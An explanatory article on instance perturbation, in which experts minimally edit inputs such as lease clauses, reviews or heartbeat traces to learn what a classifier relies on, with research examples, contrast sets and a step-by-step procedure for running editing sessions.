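# Instance Perturbation: Having Experts Edit Inputs to Find Which Features a Classifier Relies On

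## What instance perturbation is and where it was reported

Instance perturbation is a way to find out what a classifier relies on when it sorts things into categories. An expert in the subject, such as a lawyer if the classifier reads contracts, changes one input as little as possible until the classifier puts it in a different category. The expert then talks through why that change made the difference.

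Changing one word in an input can show whether a classifier relies on it. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a model that detects "toxic" comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people out of a discussion. The model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. Only that word changed, so the model must have been reacting to it.

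The edit does not explain why the model reacts that way. Garg and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, attribute the reaction to the training data, where words like "gay" appeared relatively often in comments that human raters had marked as toxic. Researchers call a feature spurious when a model uses it because it correlated with the label in training, though a knowledgeable person considers it irrelevant. Deciding what is irrelevant takes judgement, because the same swap can be harmless in one sentence and meaningful in another. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". The first arguably deserves a higher toxicity score because people use it as an insult.

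Commercial moderation services still had the problem in 2024, when *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five of them, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. One experiment swapped only the word for a group of people and compared the hate-speech scores before and after. At every service, terms for LGBTQIA+ people scored higher on average than terms for the majority group. For "gay", the average gap was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latinx people mostly scored lower than those for the majority group.

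### Classifiers, labels and boundaries

A classifier is a model that outputs a category, called a label. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the examples of a model that predicts a sentence's language and one that predicts a tree's species. An instance is a single input, such as a forum comment, a contract clause, or a heartbeat trace. A feature is any property of an instance that could affect its label. Engineers often use the word only for the quantities they feed into a model, but experts in other fields do not think in those units, so here it covers everything from a single word to a concept such as "a deadline is stated".

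Many classifiers compute a score and then use a threshold to turn it into a label. People choose the threshold rather than leaving it to training. In an example from Google, a patient has a score of 0.95 for some disease. With a threshold of 0.94, the model reports the disease. If the engineers later raise the threshold to 0.97, the model classifies the same patient as healthy, although the score hasn't changed. The moderation services that Hartmann and colleagues audited return scores and let each website choose its own threshold, and some websites send only the borderline comments to a human moderator.

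This matters when interpreting a changed label. With a threshold of 0.5, an edit that lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the label, while an edit that lowers it from 0.98 to 0.52 does not, even though the score drops much more. The toxicity example is persuasive partly because 98% and 2% fall on opposite sides of almost any threshold a website would pick.

The decision boundary is the line in the space of possible inputs where the label changes. It is easiest to picture with very few features. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) described people only by age and level of education, and had language models predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year for each of the 1,920 combinations. If one lays these combinations out on a grid and colours each square by the model's prediction, the boundary is the line where the colours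 meet. An edit moves an instance from one square to another, and a model flip is an edit that crosses the boundary and so changes the label the classifier gives.

The method uses small edits because a large enough edit can easily change the prediction. In another of their tests, Mayne and colleagues had models revise the description of a house so that its predicted price would exceed $1.5 million. In 46% of its answers, OpenAI's o3 model gave the largest house the data allowed, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That edit changes the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the number of bathrooms had any effect.

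A contract clause has no such grid. It has too many possible rewordings to try them all, and most are nonsense. Somebody has to choose which to try, and it makes sense for that to be a person who knows what the words mean in practice.

### The legal project

*Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (2021), by Park, Wang and colleagues at MIT, the University of Michigan and IBM, is the published account of lawyers doing this. The team interviewed four data scientists for 45 minutes each about how they learned what they needed from specialists in other fields. The four had built text-processing models for law, disaster recovery, customer categorization and sports. All of them needed experts' help, but experts had little time to give, and one interviewee described getting "one hour a week, not even an entire day". The data scientists therefore prepared carefully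 for meetings, often bringing examples that the model had got wrong.

The interviewee who worked in law (P1 in the paper) was building a rule-based classifier. People write the rules for such a model themselves (if a clause contains this phrase, give it that label), whereas other methods learn them from many labelled examples. P1 had few labelled examples and wanted a model whose workings people could inspect, but someone still had to know what the rules should be.

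P1 began by watching the experts label texts and listening to their reasoning, which had worked for another interviewee in disaster recovery. It worked badly in law because the lawyers' explanations assumed a lot of background knowledge, and it was often unclear how to connect what they said to the specifications of a model. P1 then asked the lawyers to take an instance, change it minimally until the model changed its label, and discuss the reasons. Park and colleagues report that this let the data scientists narrow in on the parts that should matter most to the model's decision.

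In an invented example, a classifier sorts clauses into obligations and permissions, and it labels "The tenant shall pay the rent by the first of each month" an obligation. Asked why that is right, a lawyer might answer that the clause binds the tenant. This is correct but of little use to a data scientist writing rules, who needs to know which words make the clause binding. The lawyer then edits the clause. Deleting the deadline doesn't change the label. Changing "shall" to "may" changes the label to permission, and the lawyer agrees with the new label. Changing "shall" to "is required to" also changes the label to permission, but the lawyer disagrees because the tenant must still pay. The data scientist now knows that the rules depend on the word "shall" and need to cover other ways of saying the same thing.

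The evidence from the real episode is limited to one person's recollection, reported in a few sentences of a paper mostly about a tool called Ziva. Ziva includes an editing exercise inspired by P1's, but with a different task. Park and colleagues give no sample edit from the legal project and do not say how many lawyers took part or whether the classifier became more accurate. The other three interviewees used other methods. At least one of them was pleased with the results and found that a lecture from the experts reduced the need to keep going back to them. Nobody compared the methods on the same project, so the interviews cannot show that editing works better than a good lecture.

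P1's choice of model also limits how far this example generalizes. Anyone can read the rules in a rule-based classifier, so when an edit changes the label, it is usually possible to find the rule responsible. A neural network has no list of rules, so understanding it would depend much more on the edits. P1 also probably learned more about law than about the classifier, since its rules were already readable. That is a good use of the method, but it differs from discovering what an opaque model has learned in training.

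### Why ask for an edit

Experts can more easily give reasons, which is where P1 started, or highlight the important words. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) proposed that people who label training examples also mark the passages that justify the label, called rationales. In positive film reviews, annotators highlighted words and phrases that recommended the film. The researchers then made copies of each review, each with a highlighted passage removed, and trained the classifier to be less confident in its answer on the copies than on the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

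So highlights do carry useful information about the task, but they show which words a model ought to use, and an existing model may be using something else. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, checked this by running people's highlights through trained models on six datasets. They measured how well a model could reach its original prediction from the highlighted words alone, and how far its confidence fell when they removed those words. The highlights often did poorly on one measure or the other. With the most accurate model, removing them lowered confidence by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset, where 1 would be a total loss. One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but the annotator had marked only one, and removing it made almost no difference because the other was still there. An annotator who had to keep editing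 until the label changed would have found the second attack immediately.

Legal experts also differ in what they highlight. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, had two specialists in human rights law mark the relevant facts in 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The specialists' agreement averaged 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the models tested agreed little with either of them. Carelessness was probably not the main cause. The right to a fair trial, for instance, has several parts, and the instructions did not say which part was at issue. Two lawyers could also disagree about which edit to make, but they can run both edits on the same model and see how its output changes.

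More recent work on the same court suggests that a lawyer's reasons are a poor guide to what a model relies on. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, used two automated techniques to extract the text behind a model's predictions that the court would find a violation. For ten cases, a legal expert then judged whether the extracted text supported that outcome and whether it was enough to reach it. The text from one technique failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and the text from the other failed both in seven. The model may not be responsible for all of these failures, since many of the extracts were sentence fragments and the techniques may have misrepresented what the model was using.

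Editing the input avoids some of this guesswork because the classifier responds immediately. The lawyer in the tenancy example may be convinced that the deadline matters, and deleting it shows whether it matters to the model in that clause. The edit has to be run, though, because a description of what would change the label is only another stated reason. Such descriptions can be badly wrong even when they come from the model itself, and a lawyer has no obvious advantage in predicting how someone else's classifier will behave. When Mayne and colleagues asked seven language models for the smallest change that would reverse their own prediction about a person's income, only 36% of the proposed changes reversed it. When the change didn't have to be small, 97% did, mostly by changing more than necessary.

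Highlights can also be tested by deleting them, as Carton and colleagues did. But deletion often leaves ungrammatical sentences, which Zaidan and colleagues warned could make more sophisticated text processing behave strangely. It is then hard to know whether the model's output changed because the words were gone or because the grammar was broken. An edited sentence such as "The tenant may pay the rent" could appear in a lease, so broken grammar would not explain a change in its label.

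Linguists have used the same kind of comparison for much longer. To show that a language treats two sounds as distinct, they look for a minimal pair, two words that differ only in that sound and mean different things, such as "pat" and "bat". Phonologists have an easier job than experts editing text, because a language has only a few dozen sounds to exchange. A lawyer who changes "shall" to "may" also changes the force of the clause and perhaps its tone.

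## Whose label has to change, the model's or the expert's

In the tenancy example, changing "shall" to "is required to" changed the classifier's label (a model flip) but not the lawyer's. An expert flip is an edit after which the expert says the original label is no longer right. Whoever runs a session has to decide at the start which kind of flip the expert should aim for, because that determines when to stop editing.

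P1, the data scientist on the legal project, chose edits that change the model's label, whereas Park and colleagues built Ziva around edits that change the person's. Ziva shows a person a restaurant review labelled positive or negative and, without involving a classifier, asks for an edit that makes the label "no longer justifiable". For "our server was kind", Park and colleagues suggest "our server was not kind" or "our server was rude". They designed Ziva to teach data scientists about the subject of a project that has few or no labelled examples, and may not have a model yet. One of the seven data scientists who later reviewed Ziva's output thought such material could also help explain a model's decisions, but Park and colleagues note that this is not its intended use.

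Both tasks are called instance perturbation, so they are easy to confuse. The word "counterfactual", which researchers use for an altered instance that receives a different label, is ambiguous in the same way. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as a minimal change after which the text "will be classified into a different class", without specifying who does the classifying. That depends on the purpose of the edit. The survey lists several uses, including explaining a model's predictions and adding to its training data. An edit that explains a model's predictions has to change the model's own label, whereas training data needs correct labels, so a person has to judge what the new label is.

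### The four results of one edit

Suppose the expert is a restaurant critic, and both the critic and a classifier label "Our server was kind" positive. The table gives an invented example of each possible result of an edit.

| Edited sentence | Classifier | Critic | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Our server was rude." | Negative | Negative | Both flip | The classifier responds to this change as the critic does. |
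| "Our waiter was kind." | Negative | Positive | Only the model flips | The classifier uses something the critic considers irrelevant, possibly a spurious feature. |
| "Our server was anything but kind." | Positive | Negative | Only the expert flips | The classifier misses something that matters. It may react to "kind" and ignore the words around it. |
| "Our server was kind on Tuesday." | Positive | Positive | Neither flips | The day is irrelevant to the critic, and it did not affect the classifier enough to change the label. |

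Agreement between the model's and the expert's label changes is weaker evidence than it looks. When "rude" replaces "kind" and both labels change, the classifier may have responded to "rude", or only to the loss of "kind". In the second case, it might also label "Our server was tall" negative.

The table assumes that the classifier started with the right label. Suppose it labels "The fish was to die for" negative, and changing the sentence to "The fish was superb" makes it positive. Only the model's label changes, and the change corrects an error. The interpretation is still much the same, because the classifier treats two sentences differently when the critic sees no relevant difference between them. If there are more than two labels, both the critic's and the classifier's labels can change and still disagree. For example, the critic might call an edited review neutral while the classifier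 calls it negative, so it is safer to record both new labels than only the fact that they changed.

An edit made in Ziva records only the critic's label, not the classifier's. If a data scientist sees that the critic changed "kind" to "rude" and reports that the classifier relies on "kind", they have assumed without checking that the classifier agrees with the critic. The opposite mistake is to treat a change in the classifier's label as a fact about the subject. Someone who saw the classifier label "is required to" a permission, and never asked the lawyer, could write the same error into the next version of the rules. P1 had some protection against this because the lawyers discussed the reasons for their changes.

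### How often a model follows the expert

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) collected enough expert flips to measure how often a model's label changed too. Their editors were crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rather than specialists, but most people can judge whether a review recommends a film.

The team set aside the longest fifth of the IMDb film reviews to keep the editing manageable, then took 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review, with instructions to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Many swapped or inserted adjectives. Some were more inventive, turning "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic" or putting sceptical quotation marks around "realistic". Over four weeks the researchers read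 every revision and rejected about 2%, because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They accepted neither revision for 60 reviews and kept one for each of the other 2,440, choosing at random when they had accepted both.

They also collected edits to pairs of sentences, where the label records whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Three other workers checked each new label for these pairs, and about 9% of the data was discarded. A second opinion is useful whenever an expert tries to flip a label, because someone who has just worked hard to change it is not the best judge of whether it changed.

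The team then trained several kinds of classifier on original reviews and tested them on both the original and the revised versions. A support vector machine, a simple model that here gave each word a weight, labelled 80% of the original reviews correctly but only 51% of the revised ones, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of BERT, a neural network already trained on a large body of other text, fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%.

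Every revised review was an expert flip, but the simple model gave the new label to only about half of them. The edits would have been a badly wrong description of that model, though a much closer one of BERT. The workers saw neither model, so no one could have told from the edits alone which model they described better.

Part of the reason is that the simple model had learned from words the editors left alone. It had linked "romantic" and "life" with positive reviews, and "horror", "minutes" and "script" with negative ones. Kaushik and colleagues also deleted the passages the editors had changed and trained models on what was left. Three of the five models still labeled 58% to 60% of intact reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the text they were trained on was compatible with either label. An expert who aims only for expert flips has no reason to change a word like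 "minutes", so would not find out that the model uses it.

The revised reviews were also useful for training. When trained on both versions, the support vector machine scored 83.7% on the originals and 87.3% on the revisions, because words that appeared unchanged under both labels no longer predicted either. Researchers still use such human-written edits. *iFlip* (2026), which presents a method for generating counterfactuals automatically, includes them in both training and testing.

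### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned edits that change the expert's label into a general method for testing models. A contrast set is a group of small edits to one test instance, written by experts, that usually change its correct label. Researchers wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and in most cases they had built the dataset themselves.

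Expert edits that change the correct answer were meant to fix a weakness in ordinary tests. Developers usually split one collection of examples into training and test sets, so any accidental pattern in the collection appears in both. In one set of sentence pairs, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear where the first sentence implies the second. A model can learn this pattern and score well on the test. A small edit leaves most of the accidental patterns in place but changes the correct answer, so a model that depends on them gives the wrong answer.

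Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set C(x) for an instance x as a sample from the labelled instances close to it:

C(x) ⊂ { (x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε }

Here x′ is an edited version, y′ is its correct label, d measures how far the edit has moved from the original, and ε is the greatest distance allowed. For text they do not calculate d, and rely on experts to judge what counts as a small edit. If ŷ(x′) is the model's answer, the model is consistent on the set when

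ŷ(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x).

The published consistency score is the percentage of sets in which the model gets every instance right, including the original. It measures how well the model's decision boundary matches the correct one near the original instance.

The results for five of the ten datasets were:

| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited versions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
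| IMDb: is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does an argument support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP: questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The first two columns of scores are percentages of correct answers, except for DROP, whose scores include partial credit. The rows can't be compared directly because the models and the kinds of edit differ.

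To check whether scores dropped because the edited examples were harder, the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples that other team members had written. On IMDb they scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edits, so difficulty does not explain BERT's drop there. Their own scores fell most on Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, from 95.2 to 88.4. They did not run this check on DROP, where some edits added a step of reasoning. But the model did better on those questions than on ones where the edit reversed the meaning of a phrase or changed the order of events, so the extra steps are unlikely to be the main cause of its drop.

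In about a fifth of the IMDb review pairs, the expert's label changed and BERT's did not. BERT mislabelled 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones, a total of 22.0%. It was inconsistent on 22.2% of the pairs, meaning it got at least one version wrong, so it can hardly ever have got both wrong. Because the two versions have opposite labels, a model that gets exactly one right must have given both the same label.

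The lowest consistency in the table, 17.3%, came from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser rarely got both versions of a sentence right. Gardner and colleagues concluded that it had a fixed preference for one of the two words and made almost no use of what came after "with".

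### When to keep the model out of the loop

The people who wrote the contrast sets did not look at a model's answers while editing. Gardner and colleagues argue that doing so would bias the edits towards that model's peculiarities. An editor who sees that a model gets double negatives wrong will tend to write more of them, making the test unfairly hard for that model and perhaps too easy for the next one. They do allow editors to consult a model during a handful of trial edits, to find out which phenomena are worth the effort.

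This is a good reason when the goal is to build a test for many models, but it does not apply to a session meant to find one classifier's peculiarities. If the classifier in the tenancy example mishandles "is required to", the lawyer should see that and try "must" and "has to" next. Seeing the classifier's label may still make an expert more likely to accept it, but the expert can avoid this by deciding on a label before looking.

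Adversarial examples are close to the reverse of contrast sets. Someone alters an input so that the model's label changes but the correct label does not, so only the model flips in the table of four results. Park and colleagues cite research on adversarial examples as one inspiration for Ziva's editing task, though Ziva asks people to change the correct label. Researchers often generate adversarial examples automatically and assume that the correct label stays the same. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) warns that this assumption can fill a dataset with wrong labels. For example, a program that swaps near-synonyms might turn "The decor looked inexpensive" into "The decor looked cheap". If a classifier then changes its label to negative, many critics would choose the same label, so the apparent fault in the model would be a case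 where both labels flip.

Contrast sets can reveal a fault in a model but cannot show that it has none, a limit Gardner and colleagues call "negative predictive power". A classifier that labels "rude" and "not kind" correctly may still mislabel "anything but kind", and no expert can write down every sentence near the original. They therefore treat a model's score as an upper bound on how well it matches the correct boundary near the original sentence. A session that uses model flips has the same limit. If a lawyer makes ten irrelevant changes to a clause and the label stays the same each time, an eleventh irrelevant change could still flip it.

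### Newer models

BERT and the other models in these experiments are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Newer language models still have trouble with small edits, although recent tests measure this in different ways.

Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, edited logic puzzles automatically. Their software translates a puzzle into symbols and changes one logical relation, for instance so that a blue book stands to the left of a yellow one instead of to the right. A solver then works out the correct answer, as the expert does elsewhere. The researchers tested fairly small models that anyone can download. When the edits left the correct answer unchanged, average accuracy barely changed. On one set of puzzles, Google's Gemma3-27B went from 81.2% to 82.1% after one edit and stayed there after two. Individual answers changed,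 but about as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. When the edits changed the correct answer, models sometimes still gave the old one, which Thatikonda and colleagues see as a possible sign that the models had learned answers to familiar puzzles.

A language model can also change its answer when the input is unedited, because many systems choose their words partly at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested consistency across repeated tries as well as across variants. Its 544 questions are easy for people and include counting objects in a picture. They form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

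The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across a family, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Part of this drop is expected by chance, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower score therefore doesn't prove that the variants confused the models, but it does show that one correct answer is weak evidence that a model will handle the next version of the question.

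Kelly and colleagues also used models to choose their examples, which Gardner and colleagues had avoided. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries. This suits their aim of finding easy tasks on which leading models are unreliable, but it biases the questions towards those five models' weaknesses. An unselected set of equally easy questions would probably have produced higher scores.

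## How to run a session with an expert

Park and colleagues describe P1's procedure in one sentence, which leaves most of the practical decisions to whoever runs the session. Researchers doing related work have faced many of the same decisions and have sometimes measured the consequences. Other decisions, such as how many edits to allow, have to rest on common sense. A session needs at least two people, an expert who edits the inputs and a data scientist who runs the classifier and keeps the log.

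### 1. Choose the instances

Because experts have little time, Ziva picks a small sample of texts for them to review. It first scores the words in each text using tf-idf, which gives a high score to words that appear often in that text but in few others. K-means clustering then uses these scores to sort the texts into as many groups as there are instances to review, and Ziva takes the text closest to the centre of each group. Park and colleagues reduced 8,000 restaurant reviews to ten in this way. The selection can change from one run to the next, so it is worth saving. Sorting by words also misses some differences in meaning. For example, "Our server was kind" and "our server was not kind" would probably end up in the same group because they share most of their words.

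A representative sample of inputs shows how the classifier usually behaves. If the aim is to fix faults, inputs it misclassifies are a better choice, but a session on those alone gives a distorted picture of a classifier that is usually right. The data scientists whom Park and colleagues interviewed also picked out texts containing unfamiliar keywords.

Instances near the decision boundary flip easily, so the expert gets more flips per hour, but those flips are less informative because almost any change could cause one. A flip from a score of 0.95 takes more work and is harder to dismiss as an accident. If the classifier outputs scores, the log should include the starting score.

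A session can combine these kinds of instance. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in a tool for researchers who study the internals of language models. These researchers can split a model's internal activity into thousands of components, each active on particular kinds of text, and have other language models describe what each component responds to. (Researchers call these components features too, but they are parts of the model, not properties of an instance.) Experts used DECODE to check the descriptions. The tool recommended typical cases first, then borderline ones, then ones on which several classifiers disagreed. It started with typical cases because the experts' answers were used to train a classifier, which could not reliably identify borderline cases from only a few answers. A finished classifier doesn't have this problem, but clear cases are still a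 good place for an expert to learn the task.

### 2. Record the expert's view first

The expert labels the original instance before seeing the classifier's label. Before each run, the expert also writes down the label they think is correct for the edited version and the label they expect the classifier to give it. The two differ when the expert expects the classifier to make a mistake.

Writing these down first matters because people adjust their views to fit a model's prediction. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), 14 doctors and medical students classified heartbeats with a model's help. Seven leaned towards the right answer at some point and then found reasons to accept the model's wrong one. One had begun to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model called it normal, and talked herself into agreeing.

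Kim and colleagues noticed a similar effect. One of their three experts read the machine-written descriptions before looking at the examples and later had to reverse three judgements. The other two formed their own interpretation first and did not have this problem. Three people are too few to prove much, but having experts write down their own label first takes only a few seconds.

### 3. Agree on the permitted edits

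Deletion is the simplest kind of edit. In a separate exercise in Ziva, people shorten a text, mostly by deleting words, until only the part that justifies the label remains. For example, "That's right. The red velvet cake... ohhhh.. it was rich and moist" becomes "The cake was rich and moist". Doing this first can help, because if the classifier gives the short version the same label, the expert has fewer words to work through. However, the classifier may treat short texts differently from the longer ones it will be used on.

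Replacements and additions can test more than deletions can. Kaushik and colleagues' editors changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", and "more and more intriguing" to "only slightly more intriguing". The second edit keeps "intriguing", so it tests whether a classifier uses the words around it. An expert limited to swapping adjectives for their opposites couldn't make that edit.

Gardner and colleagues recommend listing the phenomena that matter before anyone starts editing. For leases, the list might include words that require or permit something, deadlines, exceptions, and who has to act. A list also helps experts who can't think of an edit to try. This happened to some participants in the heartbeat study, especially the students, and one of Ziva's users asked for the software to suggest antonyms.

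Other kinds of data need their own operations. The heartbeat study used recordings with 125 measurements per second, so a beat lasting a second and a half is nearly 190 numbers, and doctors don't think about a heartbeat one number at a time. After discussions with a cardiologist, the researchers settled on four operations: amplify, dampen, stretch and compress. A doctor could apply each one to the whole beat or a selected part.

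The expert also should not add a sentence that states the label, such as "This is a permission", because the result reveals little about how the classifier labels ordinary clauses. Kaushik and colleagues' rules against incoherent text and unnecessary changes make sense here too.

### 4. Decide what the expert sees

An expert who sees only labels cannot tell when an edit nearly changed one. Showing the score would reveal this, but it may also tempt the expert to push the score up or down with wording that nobody would use. Scores can also be confusing, and eight of the 14 participants in the heartbeat study had trouble judging a prediction's reliability from a probability and highlighted parts of the trace. A reasonable compromise is to show the expert only the label while the data scientist logs the score and mentions it if the expert gets stuck.

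The other choice is when to show the expert the results. Showing them after every edit lets the expert follow up on a surprise immediately. If the expert instead writes several edits before the data scientist runs any of them, the classifier's outputs cannot influence what the expert tries. A session can do both, starting with a batch of three or four edits and then switching to immediate results. The batch records what the expert thought was important before learning anything about this classifier.

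### 5. Edit until the label changes or the limit is reached

The expert starts with the smallest change that seems likely to matter. If the label stays the same, it is better at first to return to the original input than to build on the last edit, because each result then depends on a single change. If no single change flips the label, the expert can combine changes.

The data scientist should set a limit beforehand on how many edits the expert can make to each instance, or how many minutes they can spend on it. Otherwise the expert will tend to keep editing until the prediction flips, and with enough attempts it probably will. Ten edits per instance is a workable starting point, though nobody seems to have tested which limit is best. If the expert reaches the limit without flipping the prediction, the data scientist should log that as a result.

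### 6. Undo the changes one at a time

People often change more than they need to, so an edit that flips the label may include changes that had no effect. The aim of this step is to find a minimal flip set, meaning a set of changes that together flip the label, where undoing any one restores the original label.

Suppose a classifier labels this invented clause an obligation: "The landlord shall repair the roof and shall insure the building." After several attempts, the expert has "The landlord may repair the roof and gutters and may insure the building", which the classifier labels a permission. The expert then works backwards:

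1. Removing "and gutters" leaves the label at permission, so the gutters were unnecessary and stay out.
2. Restoring the first "shall" brings back obligation, so the expert changes it to "may" again.
3. Restoring the second "shall" also brings back obligation, so that "may" has to stay too.

The minimal flip set is the two changes from "shall" to "may". Neither change flips the label alone, so an expert who tried each one separately and then stopped would have concluded that "shall" didn't matter.

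Undoing each of *k* changes once takes *k* runs, while testing every partial combination takes 2^*k* − 2. For five changes, that is 5 runs instead of 30. If the expert permanently removes a change, they need to check the remaining ones again, because a change that was necessary before may no longer be. The expert can stop when a full round removes nothing.

The log should record the order in which the expert undoes the changes, because if either of two changes would have been enough on its own, the one undone first will look unnecessary. Some changes have to be undone together. If the expert made a subject plural and adjusted the verb to match, undoing only one of these would leave a grammatical error.

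### 7. Check the edited instance

The expert now says whether the edited instance is realistic and confirms its correct label. A second expert can judge both better, especially one who has not seen the original.

*ECG-RSI* (2026) used a staged check of this kind on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Two physicians independently reviewed 240 recordings that software had altered. They first assessed the shape of the trace without knowing what the software was supposed to have changed, then compared the original and edited versions. They judged that the edit had achieved its target in 82% of cases and had left everything else unchanged in 79%.

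People may edit more carefully than this software did, but an edit meant to change one thing can easily change another. Sometimes this is unavoidable, as with two of the targets, heart rate and the time between beats, because changing either one changes the other.

For a lease, a second lawyer could read the edited clause without seeing the original, say whether it could appear in a real contract, and label it. The second lawyer would then compare both versions and point out anything that had changed besides the intended edit. If the clause could never appear in a lease, a change in the classifier's prediction may show only how it handles strange input.

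### 8. Discuss and log the result

The discussion should start with the expert's prediction. If it was wrong, the expert and the data scientist can each suggest a reason and choose an edit to test it. The expert may notice that an edit changed a clause's legal force, while the data scientist may know that the training data contained hardly any clauses of that type.

The log should include edits that changed nothing, because they can reveal faults that a log of only successful flips would miss. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine-learning researcher examining a model already in commercial use. The researcher edited several examples by hand, then plotted how the output changed as each feature varied. One feature that should have been important had no effect on any example. A bug had kept the feature from reaching the model, and nobody had noticed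 for some time.

### When the same input gets different labels

A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so when a classifier is built on one, a single changed label doesn't prove that an edit had any effect. How much the answers vary depends largely on the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. In *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025), raising the temperature from zero to 1.5 reduced Mistral Large's consistency over three runs from 97% to 83% in one labelling task and from 91% to 61% in another.

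Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove the variation. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) had three language models sort German survey answers into categories twice, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, the number that determines the random choices. Only one model assigned identical categories both times, although the other two came close. *BT-APE* (2026), which classifies software requirements, attributes some of the remaining variation to hardware and to how servers batch requests. It runs each input three times and takes the majority label.

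Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, added a category for unstable answers. They ran a language model five times on each of 3,850 passages from British police logs, looking for signs of problems such as mental illness and homelessness. When the model found no evidence, all five runs nearly always agreed. When it found strong evidence, all five agreed only about half to two-thirds of the time. They therefore accepted "no evidence" or "strong evidence" only if at least three runs gave that label and fewer than two gave the other, and called everything else uncertain.

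A label that stays the same across repeated runs can still be wrong, so the expert still has to judge whether it is correct. Relins and Birks reviewed 34 passages that had passed this test as strong evidence of substance misuse, and judged the label too strong or mistaken in 18.

For an editing session, the important question is how often an edit with no effect will look like a flip. Suppose a model labels a clause an obligation in 60% of runs and a permission in 40%, and the expert makes an edit that leaves those odds unchanged. If the runs are independent, the chances are:

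| Votes needed for a label | Original labelled obligation | Edited version labelled permission | False flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 32% | 22% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 9% | 3% |

Taking the majority label from five runs hardly helps with a clause this close to the boundary. Requiring at least four of the five runs to agree helps a great deal, mainly because the original clause will usually fail to meet that threshold for either label. The data scientist should then treat the clause as uncertain and choose another instance.

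Trying many edits brings the problem back. If this clause passes as an obligation and the expert then tries ten edits that have no effect, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will get four votes for permission. Running every apparent flip another five times and requiring four votes again reduces that chance to about 7%. Starting with an instance that gets the same label in all five runs reduces it further, because a clause this unstable would rarely qualify.

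The instructions to the model also have to stay the same throughout the session. If the data scientist changes them halfway through, even just to tidy the wording, the earlier and later results are no longer comparable. In one demonstration of *LLMbench* (2026), a tool that can make small changes to a prompt, adding a full stop produced a text that overlapped with the original output by only 33%. Some of that difference may have been random, and a label is likely to vary less than a long piece of writing.

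### Software for editing

For short texts, a spreadsheet and a way to run the classifier are enough. Records with many fields are easier to edit in a purpose-built tool. Google's open-source What-If Tool displays an instance's features in an editable list. The user changes a value, reruns the model and sees the new score and how much it changed. The user can also copy an instance to compare several small edits with the original.

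It is worth moving a number in both directions, because moving it in only one can mislead. Wexler and colleagues edited inputs to a neural network that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Raising one person's capital gains, the profit from selling investments, from $3,411 to $20,000 increased the score for high income from 0.336 to 0.991. However, the most similar person whom the model placed in the high-income group had no capital gains at all. The model had learned to associate small gains with low income, while a value of zero counted much less against a person. An expert who only raised the number might miss this and conclude that the model simply treats larger gains as a sign of a higher income.

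Wexler and colleagues hoped that journalists and activists would use the tool, but most of its users had some experience of machine learning, because they had to supply a trained model and a dataset. A data scientist would normally have to set it up for an expert.

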